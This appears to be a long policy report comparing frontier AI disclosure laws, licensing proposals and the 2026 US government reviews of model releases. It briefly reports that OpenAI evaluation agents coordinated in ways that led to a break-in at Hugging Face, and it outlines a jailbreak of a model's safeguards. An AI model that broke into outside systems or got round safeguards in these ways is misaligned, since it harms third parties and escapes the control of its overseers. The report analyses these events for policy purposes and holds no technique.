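SB 53 took effect in January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) states, not in January 2027, the date CSIS gives. Illinois's enacted text sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, like New York's, rather than the 15 days CSIS lists. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) confirms that the 15-day deadline is California's. The shorter deadline gives officials an earlier warning but less complete information, so New York and Illinois let companies amend their reports later.

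The EU's definition of a serious incident is much wider than the American ones. It includes the death of a single person, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment. If the model had helped cause the three deaths in the hospital, its developer would have to report them within ten days. The deadline for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is two days.

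The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion. The European maximum for the larger company would be $300 million. New York's legislators had planned heavier fines but reduced them in the final version of March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry a large American developer more than the fine.

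New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and contact details, not the safety of its models, so the requirement only looks like a licence. Developers also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. In Illinois, failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

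CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments that leading AI companies made in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. The most demanding proposals failed, as SB 1047 was vetoed and New York's legislators removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

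CSIS found no agreement on third-party evaluation, but it uses that term for two different checks. In Illinois, an auditor examines whether a company followed its framework and the disclosure rules. Under the EU Code, an evaluator tests the model itself, though a company may skip this if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or if the model is similar to one already considered safe. A legislature could reasonably want either check without the other.

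The nine frameworks agree on the basic duties, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem because, as CSIS points out, many of the same experts, advocacy groups and companies helped write them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU Code. One of the nine came from a company that the rules would cover, and another was probably negotiated with the industry. The overlap therefore shows mainly what large developers will accept, and CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum.

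### Is disclosure too weak or too heavy?

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos shows why disclosure requirements may be too weak. CSIS argues that no American authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the same model for commercial reasons. Under SB 53, such a company would have had to publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessment, but it could then have released the model.

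Publicity lets customers leave a company with a poor safety record, insurers charge it more, and courts use its published promises against it. These reactions take time, and they do little for the victims of an attack in the first week after a model's release. The case for requiring more is therefore strongest where the harm would be sudden and irreversible. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes mandatory government vetting of frontier models before release for this reason, with bioweapons and sophisticated cyberattacks as its main examples.

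The weakness of companies' voluntary safety work gives this argument some support. CSIS cites the 2025 safety index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation. The index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. SaferAI, which also rates developers, gave the best company 34% for the maturity of its risk management. The 2025 index predates SB 53, so it cannot show that disclosure laws fail, but it does show how much a company can leave undone when nobody checks its work.

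The Trump administration took the opposite view of a bill in Utah. HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required a child protection plan from those with popular chatbots that children could foreseeably use, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

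The reason may be the administration's wider policy, which is to replace state AI laws with one light national framework. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. Disclosure duties that are cheap individually can become expensive when 50 states each set their own definitions, deadlines and forms. They can also have harmful side effects. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes a California law that required large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Because the law threatened users' privacy, Newsom asked legislators to repair it before it took effect, but by then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia.

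This is a reasonable argument for a single federal rule, but it does not show that HB 286 required too much. California already required large developers to write a safety plan and report incidents, and it lets whistleblowers sue, so Utah's main addition was the child protection plan, which legislators could have removed. If the bill was still "unfixable" without that plan, the objection was presumably to any state regulating frontier developers. States can also reduce the duplication themselves. Illinois will let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one appears, and New York's law allows the same for incident reports.

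Some advocates of light regulation accept mandatory disclosure. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

### What the first laws have produced

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026, and it has not yet produced much public evidence. California does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Each state will combine its reports and remove the companies' names. A low number of incidents will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the models were safe, that companies failed to report or that few events met the narrow definition.

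Frameworks are easier to count, but it is hard to tell whether the law caused them, because twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. *Introducing SB53.info*, a post written before the bill passed, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably already met most of its requirements through their model cards, the documents they publish about each new model's abilities and risks. The bill would make them disclose more about outside assessments, while developers such as xAI, which generally published no model cards, would have to start publishing them. Any effect of SB 53 should therefore be easiest to see in what the less open companies have published since January 2026.

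## Requiring a licence before training or release

A licence adds a government veto to the duty to disclose. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines compulsory tests with a veto when it licenses medicines, and argue that each strengthens the other. The regulator can insist on good tests because no medicine can be sold without them. Companies also test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers.

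### From application to recall

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, included most of the steps of a licensing scheme. It lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended. The bill would have required developers to notify a new office in the Commerce Department before releasing any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and was either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The office would have designed a test, and the developer would have run it and submitted the results.

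The test would have compared the model with a "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attack without any frontier model. Suppose novices succeed at a harmless stand-in for a pathogen experiment in 4% of attempts with a search engine, 12% with the model, and 5% with the model once its safeguards are switched on. The office would have to decide whether the developer had done enough about the remaining one-point increase over the baseline, and the bill sets no numerical threshold. Because the baseline excludes every frontier model, including those already on sale, the office could also refuse to license a model that gave criminals nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

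The office would have had 90 days to complete a review and five more to announce the result. If it prohibited the release, it would have had to explain why. The company could then have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a 90-day limit. A company that sought a second review and then appealed could have waited about nine months.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed licensing design that borrows from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. The licence would state how the company may offer the model and which safeguards it must maintain, and the regulator could recall the model if new dangers appeared after approval. *Certified Safe* also argues that any regulator able to force a recall is a licensing authority "in all but name". That goes too far, because an agency that can only recall a model acts after people have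 started using it.

### Licences to train, to release and to do business

The Romney bill dealt with release. *Certified Safe* proposes a separate licence before training. A company planning to use more than 10^26 FLOP would have to submit the model's design and training data, its expected computing use, its safety measures and details of its data centres' security. It would also have to predict how capable the model would be at several points during training.

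The company would then test saved versions of the model during training. If the model was ahead of the forecast, for example by matching the best existing systems after only a third of its training, the regulator could demand tighter security or a pause. Meanwhile, the company and the regulator would agree on the requirements for release, so that much of the paperwork would be done by the time the model was finished.

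*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gives several reasons for requiring a licence before training. Thieves can steal a model before its release, employees and hired testers use it long before customers do, and a company may never release it at all. There are precedents in the United States, where an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone flies it and laboratories must register before they handle certain dangerous pathogens. The drawback is that the regulator has to judge a forecast, because there is no model to test before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests working up to pre-approval in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a written argument that each run was acceptably safe, and finally need permission.

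A licence can also cover the whole company, as a bank's does. Representative Jayapal's federal charter takes this approach. A company-wide licence suits questions about ownership, management and security, which change slowly, and it need not delay each new model. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. Revoking the charter would also take all the company's products off the market, including harmless ones, so officials would probably hesitate to do it.

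### The proposals of 2023 and their successors

The idea gained wide public attention on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a more cautious version in July. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where milder rules looked inadequate, and might be excessive for the systems of the time. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would have made licences conditional on risk management, testing before release, control of training data and incident reporting.

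Two years later the same senators proposed a weaker requirement. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would bar a company from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP unless it took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over its code, training data and weights on request. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a company could release a model even if it did badly. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, possibly including licences, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A broader draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office contains a similar testing programme.

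The leading companies disagreed about the veto in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had published a framework that would let the government block or delay models that posed catastrophic risks. The framework would apply to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared this power to grounding an unsafe aircraft.

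OpenAI's plan of the same month, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, also calls for a compulsory evaluation by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI's proposal is therefore much weaker than Altman's in 2023.

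The most restrictive proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, announced in September 2026. It would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules and a process for reviewing models, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, defined partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. AI may already be close to meeting that definition. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A separate Sanders bill, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would stop the construction of large AI data centres until the law required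 federal approval of AI products before release.

### The case for a licence

The best argument for a licence is that nobody can undo severe harms after a release, and the developer pays only part of their cost. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion and be worth another $1 billion to its users, but had a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, which is more than the total benefit of $3 billion. But if the company is worth $50 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it would earn from the release.

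Neither a lawsuit nor a larger fine would change that calculation. A licensing requirement could stop the release, but only if the regulator could tell this model from a safe one.

Licensing also gives companies a reason to cooperate. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that rich technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense, whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug without approval. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so it wants to keep the regulator's trust for the next application. AI developers probably have this motive too, because customers move quickly to newer models.

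### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The company had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a drug could be sold, according to *Certified Safe*, and in 1962 it also required proof that the drug works.

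The FDA now reviews results from tests on animals, then healthy volunteers, then patients. It can take 30 days to consider a plan for a trial, and each phase of trials lasts from a few months to four years. The FDA then aims to decide on a standard application within about ten months.

A rough AI equivalent of a drug trial compares novices who work with a model to novices who work without one. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the results would be harder to interpret because drug regulators know where to look for harm, such as in the liver, and have long records of how often it occurs. People can also change what an AI model can do by training it further or connecting it to new software, whereas a pill is the same in every pharmacy. Finally, the people in a drug trial are not trying to make the drug hurt someone.

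Aircraft regulators rely on precise physical requirements. Once a twin-engine airliner has climbed to 400 feet after take-off, for instance, it must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%, and its emergency lights must last ten minutes after a crash landing. Certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years. Engineers can calculate how a wing will behave in conditions it has not flown in, but nobody can predict how an AI model will behave in untested conditions by examining its weights. Amodei's comparison therefore works better for the power to ground an aircraft than for the testing that comes before that decision.

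When an aircraft design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions to its standard requirements. It wrote 32 for the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft. An AI regulator could usefully do the same when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer by itself.

Most of the review of a nuclear reactor takes place on paper, before anyone builds it. The applicant must show, for example, that if the reactor lost its coolant, the metal around the fuel would stay below about 1,200°C. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about six years to certify a small reactor designed by NuScale, finishing in January 2023. In May 2025, the president ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

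Belfield proposes a similar written argument, called a safety case, for large training runs. A developer can write one, but it would lack the evidence that makes a reactor's safety case convincing. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have no comparable records on how often models deceive their testers or determined users defeat safeguards.

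The nuclear comparison works better for enforcement. Reactors are hard to build in secret, and frontier training runs are hard to hide because they need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. Belfield expected that a regulator would need to watch only five to ten companies. Enforcement would become harder if developers learned to produce dangerous models cheaply.

### Objections and replies

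The most serious objection is that there is no agreed safety test. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises this objection to the White House's reviews of new models in 2026, arguing that nobody knows what made the delayed models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* agrees that testers cannot yet say when they have tested enough, and proposes using licensed private verifiers to develop the science.

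Even a fairly good test would make many mistakes. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would refuse 27 models, 19 of them safe, and approve 2 dangerous ones. Licensing might still be worthwhile if each dangerous model could cause a catastrophe and a refusal meant only a few more months of work. It would not be if refusals were final or the harms were small.

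Supporters can answer that the FDA did not begin with modern clinical trials either. Carpenter and Ezell describe how its standards developed alongside pharmacology. They also warn that testers look for the dangers they have already imagined. Banks went through stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none assumed a severe enough fall in house prices. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would sensibly make companies submit to testing now, but would not set a pass mark until officials had seen some results.

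Dean Ball's objection that the risks are too varied for one licensing body is easier to answer. The Romney bill covered only five kinds of threat, and eight federal agencies would each have had to lend the office at least one employee. But that list leaves out the loss of human control over AI, which Anthropic's framework includes and which no agency has much experience testing for.

Ball also calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power" over such a fundamental technology. An official who can hold up a product worth billions of dollars could use that power to punish a company for its politics or to extract a favour unrelated to safety. Deadlines, written reasons and appeals help. But under the Romney bill, appeals went to the Secretary of Commerce, the superior of the official who had refused the licence, so a company with a political grievance would have wanted to appeal to a court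 instead. OpenAI's plan adds another protection by letting a release go ahead when the regulator misses its deadline, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the rule would then be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. Critics also say that licences protect the largest companies, which can best afford the process.

Delay matters more in AI than in medicine because models go out of date faster. In 2026 OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress cites a report of 8 July that the administration had approved it. Astra came out on 3 September, 57 days after that report. A 90-day review that began in July would still have been under way. *Certified Safe* proposes reviewing the model during training to save time. The regulator could also exempt small updates, but it would have to define "small". Carpenter and Ezell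 point out that even modest changes to a model can alter its risks.

Neel Guha and colleagues argue more generally in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are often poorly matched to their aims. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has this problem. Its testers are supposed to measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include both cyberattacks on infrastructure and a significant erosion of healthy labour markets. Before release, a laboratory can learn something about the risk of cyberattacks but very little about the effect on labour markets, which depends on how thousands of employers use the model. A licence is a better tool if the law limits it to harms that a test could reveal and that would be hard to reverse.

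### China's registration system

China has run an approval system since August 2023, when its interim rules on generative AI took effect. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, sees American policy moving in the same direction. The Chinese rules apply to services open to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. They do not require permission to train a model or use one for internal research.

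A provider first assesses its own service, then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. If that office is satisfied, it passes the application to the national administration for a decision. A company that builds a product on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure, which is one way to avoid a full review of every variation.

China also sets numerical pass marks. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a provider needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It needs another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. Regulators could agree on such a test because the government had already decided which answers were unacceptable. Many of the questions concern political speech and other forbidden content, so a high score is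 weak evidence that the model could not help someone make a pathogen.

The national administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. That many approvals suggests that the system has not restricted the market to a few giants. There is less evidence on delay. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, among the first approved services, but the rules were still being written for most of those months. The official lists cover only approved services and don't record how long they waited or how many companies were refused or never applied.

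## Government review of model releases in the United States in 2026

Chinese companies know that they need approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. No law required American companies to get such approval in 2026, and President Trump disclaimed any plan for such a requirement in a June executive order. That summer, however, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and officials persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third.

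### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding ways into computer systems. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not trained it to do this. The company said in a statement quoted by California Insider that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing software. Anthropic gave access to a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, and to the US government, under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026).

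About a month later, the Commerce Department announced that its evaluation centre, CAISI, would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The White House was meanwhile drafting a broader arrangement, which some officials had publicly likened to an FDA for AI. Under the draft, developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before sharing it with selected partners. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House called off a signing ceremony in late May after it had already invited AI executives. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

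He signed a nearly identical order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, with the 90 days cut to 30. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next. Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer, although press accounts usually describe the period as ending at public release.

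Section 3(c) bars reading that part of the order as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it does not limit officials' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### What the June directive barred

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that American and British officials had reviewed the model before launch. On 10 June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

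On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it was an "is informed" letter, which the department's export office uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before it let a foreign national use either model. The requirement covered employees on temporary visas but not US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

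The directive did not bar Americans from using the models, but they lost access because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) and had only 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to its statement and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Mondaq writes that the company disabled only the most powerful version of Fable, which looks like a mistake.

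The two sides disagree about what provoked the letter. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), and that the result could work as a cyber weapon. He said officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. The R Street Institute quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked only what "normal defenders" would ask. That favours Anthropic's account, though it doesn't show what else the technique might have produced.

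The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to people from every country. It is unclear whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question, because the user never receives the model's weights. The department could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive.

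### How access returned

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, after the public had been without Fable for 19 days.

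Accounts differ on whether Mythos remained restricted after the government lifted restrictions on Fable. Business Standard says it did, and S&P Global (2026) calls the reversal partial. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither model needed an export licence any longer, in a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The most likely explanation is that Anthropic chose to keep Mythos limited to vetted partners. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) noted at the time that the company was already restricting access before the directive.

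Lutnick's letter also listed Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. He wrote publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners instead of the general public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company did this at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration approved customers case by case and that outsiders did not know the criteria. OpenAI's tests had placed the model below the company's highest level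 of hacking risk. Officials conducted this review before they had finished the voluntary framework, which was due in August.

OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cybersecurity defenders and others. The clearance that Axios reported on 8 July came 12 days after the preview began, well within the 90 days the Romney bill would have allowed for a review.

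### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete but did not publish it, although The Next Web reports that the document is not classified. Officials showed it to invited companies on 4 August and did not let them photograph it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition, and it excludes open models. Several officials share responsibility for the review. While the government examines a model, the company must store it securely, log who uses it, and limit its own employees' access.

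Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that participants were also told to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. In May, OpenAI agents that were evaluating an unreleased model began coordinating in ways that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A review that starts 30 days before release could easily come too late for an incident like that. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the framework also had no process for publicly reporting such incidents.

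On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that the president called "morally binding". ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists its four layers of control, none of which involves the government. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the process. The accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). By contrast, Illinois's law bars financial ties between auditor and developer.

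### October to December

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy across a Cabinet that *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes as fiercely divided. The force told developers to report incidents and began work on a 120-day clock that runs into February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said the government would find ways to check companies' safety claims itself (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

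Kupor also said the group would focus less on assessing what models can do and more on holding developers to existing criminal and civil law. However, legal experts cited in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* said that product-liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that on 4 November the other vice chair, Emil Michael, promised to publish within two weeks all the laws that apply to AI developers. The next day, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

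In early December the accord was still voluntary, and members of Congress had not agreed on the core of a federal law or on whether it should override state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics on the left and the right call the system de facto licensing because it is voluntary in law but makes release depend on official consent in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that several steps together created a licence, though none did so alone, since officials now influence the standards, the choice of early customers and the release date. A president could, for example, give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's. The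 think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to leaving such decisions to the president alone.

The libertarian Cato Institute worries more about speech. It argues that an administration that can act without criteria or published reasons could punish a company because its chatbot seemed "too woke" and call the punishment a safety measure. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

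Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains how a voluntary system can become compulsory without a government order. The threshold is classified, so a company must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose who gets early access, so taking part has commercial value. Reddy thinks it unlikely, after what happened to Anthropic, that developers will decline to take part and make the framework irrelevant.

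Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export office, gave the critics their best evidence at a House hearing in July. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the path in the June order. According to Cato, Michael has since said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

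The charge of de facto licensing fits GPT-5.6 well, because OpenAI wanted a general launch and waited for approval. The Anthropic case was closer to an actual licence, which the government imposed under export law after release. It is harder to tell how far the charge applies to later models, because the administration does not publish its rules or decisions. But a threat can influence developers even if the government never carries it out, and Kessler's answer made the threat fairly plain.

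### The government's case

The administration's strongest argument is that the danger was immediate. If Sacks's account is right, officials had evidence that people could turn a publicly available model into a cyber weapon, and the company had refused to act. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, while an ordinary rule requires notice and public comment. Congress had passed no law for this situation, so officials had to use an old power or wait. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon, and that the law did not require him to consult other departments.

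Even if Sacks's account is right, a restriction by nationality was poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal could have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to keep it open to Americans, while the restriction would have locked out some of the foreign engineers needed to repair the safeguards, as Rozenshtein points out. A temporary order to withdraw the public version until Anthropic fixed the flaw would have matched the danger better, but no statute clearly allowed one.

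Officials can also correctly say that companies kept a legal choice, since the June order requires nothing of developers and OpenAI described its own delay as a response to a request. But OpenAI agreed to that request two weeks after the government had used its power against a competitor, whose public model was still offline.

Michael, like Thierer, would rather enforce existing law after a release than regulate in advance, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. This position is coherent but hard to reconcile with approving OpenAI's customers one by one before a general launch.

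### Compared with a lawful licence

The American system lacked most features of ordinary licensing. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the standard it must meet, receives a decision by a set date with reasons it can challenge, and faces the same rules as its competitors.

| | June directive | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | No | No | No; the threshold is classified |
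| Reasons | No specifics in the letter | None published by the government | No published duty to give them |
| Deadline for the government | None; lifted after 18 days | None published; cleared after 12 days | Up to 30 days of access |
| Appeal | No special procedure; a lawsuit was possible | No formal decision to appeal | None published |
| Equal treatment | Applied to one company | Request to one company | Closed models only; text shown to invited companies |

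Some secrecy about the standard is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact test could train its model to pass. But the government could publish the level of ability that triggers a review and keep the test questions secret. China's regulators publish their pass marks. American developers have less information, and one person familiar with the framework summarised its definition of a frontier model to Axios as "you know what I mean". The law firm Ropes & Gray says the public will have no chance to comment on classified criteria, as it normally would on a federal standard.

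The lack of written reasons also made the June dispute harder to resolve. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, so it had to work out from other reports what the government wanted fixed. Officials could have given the company the technical details in confidence and published a short summary.

The 30-day limit is the system's best feature, though it only caps how long the government has a model before trusted partners get it. There is no public explanation of what happens if officials still object on the thirtieth day. The company could legally go ahead, but after Kessler's remarks it might not dare to.

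Legion Legaltech sued within 11 days of the directive, so Cato overstates its case in claiming that a company has no way to reach the courts. But a lawsuit would probably have taken much longer than the 18 days the controls lasted. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government. OpenAI was in an even weaker position because it had agreed to a request, which left it with no decision to challenge.

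Equal treatment is the hardest of the five to defend. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. The government's best reply is that Anthropic had refused a request whereas OpenAI complied, but that would base the difference in treatment on the companies' willingness to cooperate rather than on the danger of their models.

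The August framework also treats companies unequally. Smaller developers were not at the meeting and may not know whether the rules cover them. The review does not cover open-weight models, but some of their developers told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that the government had "approved". Trusted partners get the most capable models before their competitors do, and the rules for selecting these partners are unpublished.

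## Choosing which models and companies a rule covers

In August 2026, smaller developers could not tell whether the White House's review framework applied to them. Most AI laws avoid this problem by setting a threshold, a number that a company can compare with its own figures.

### What a threshold has to do

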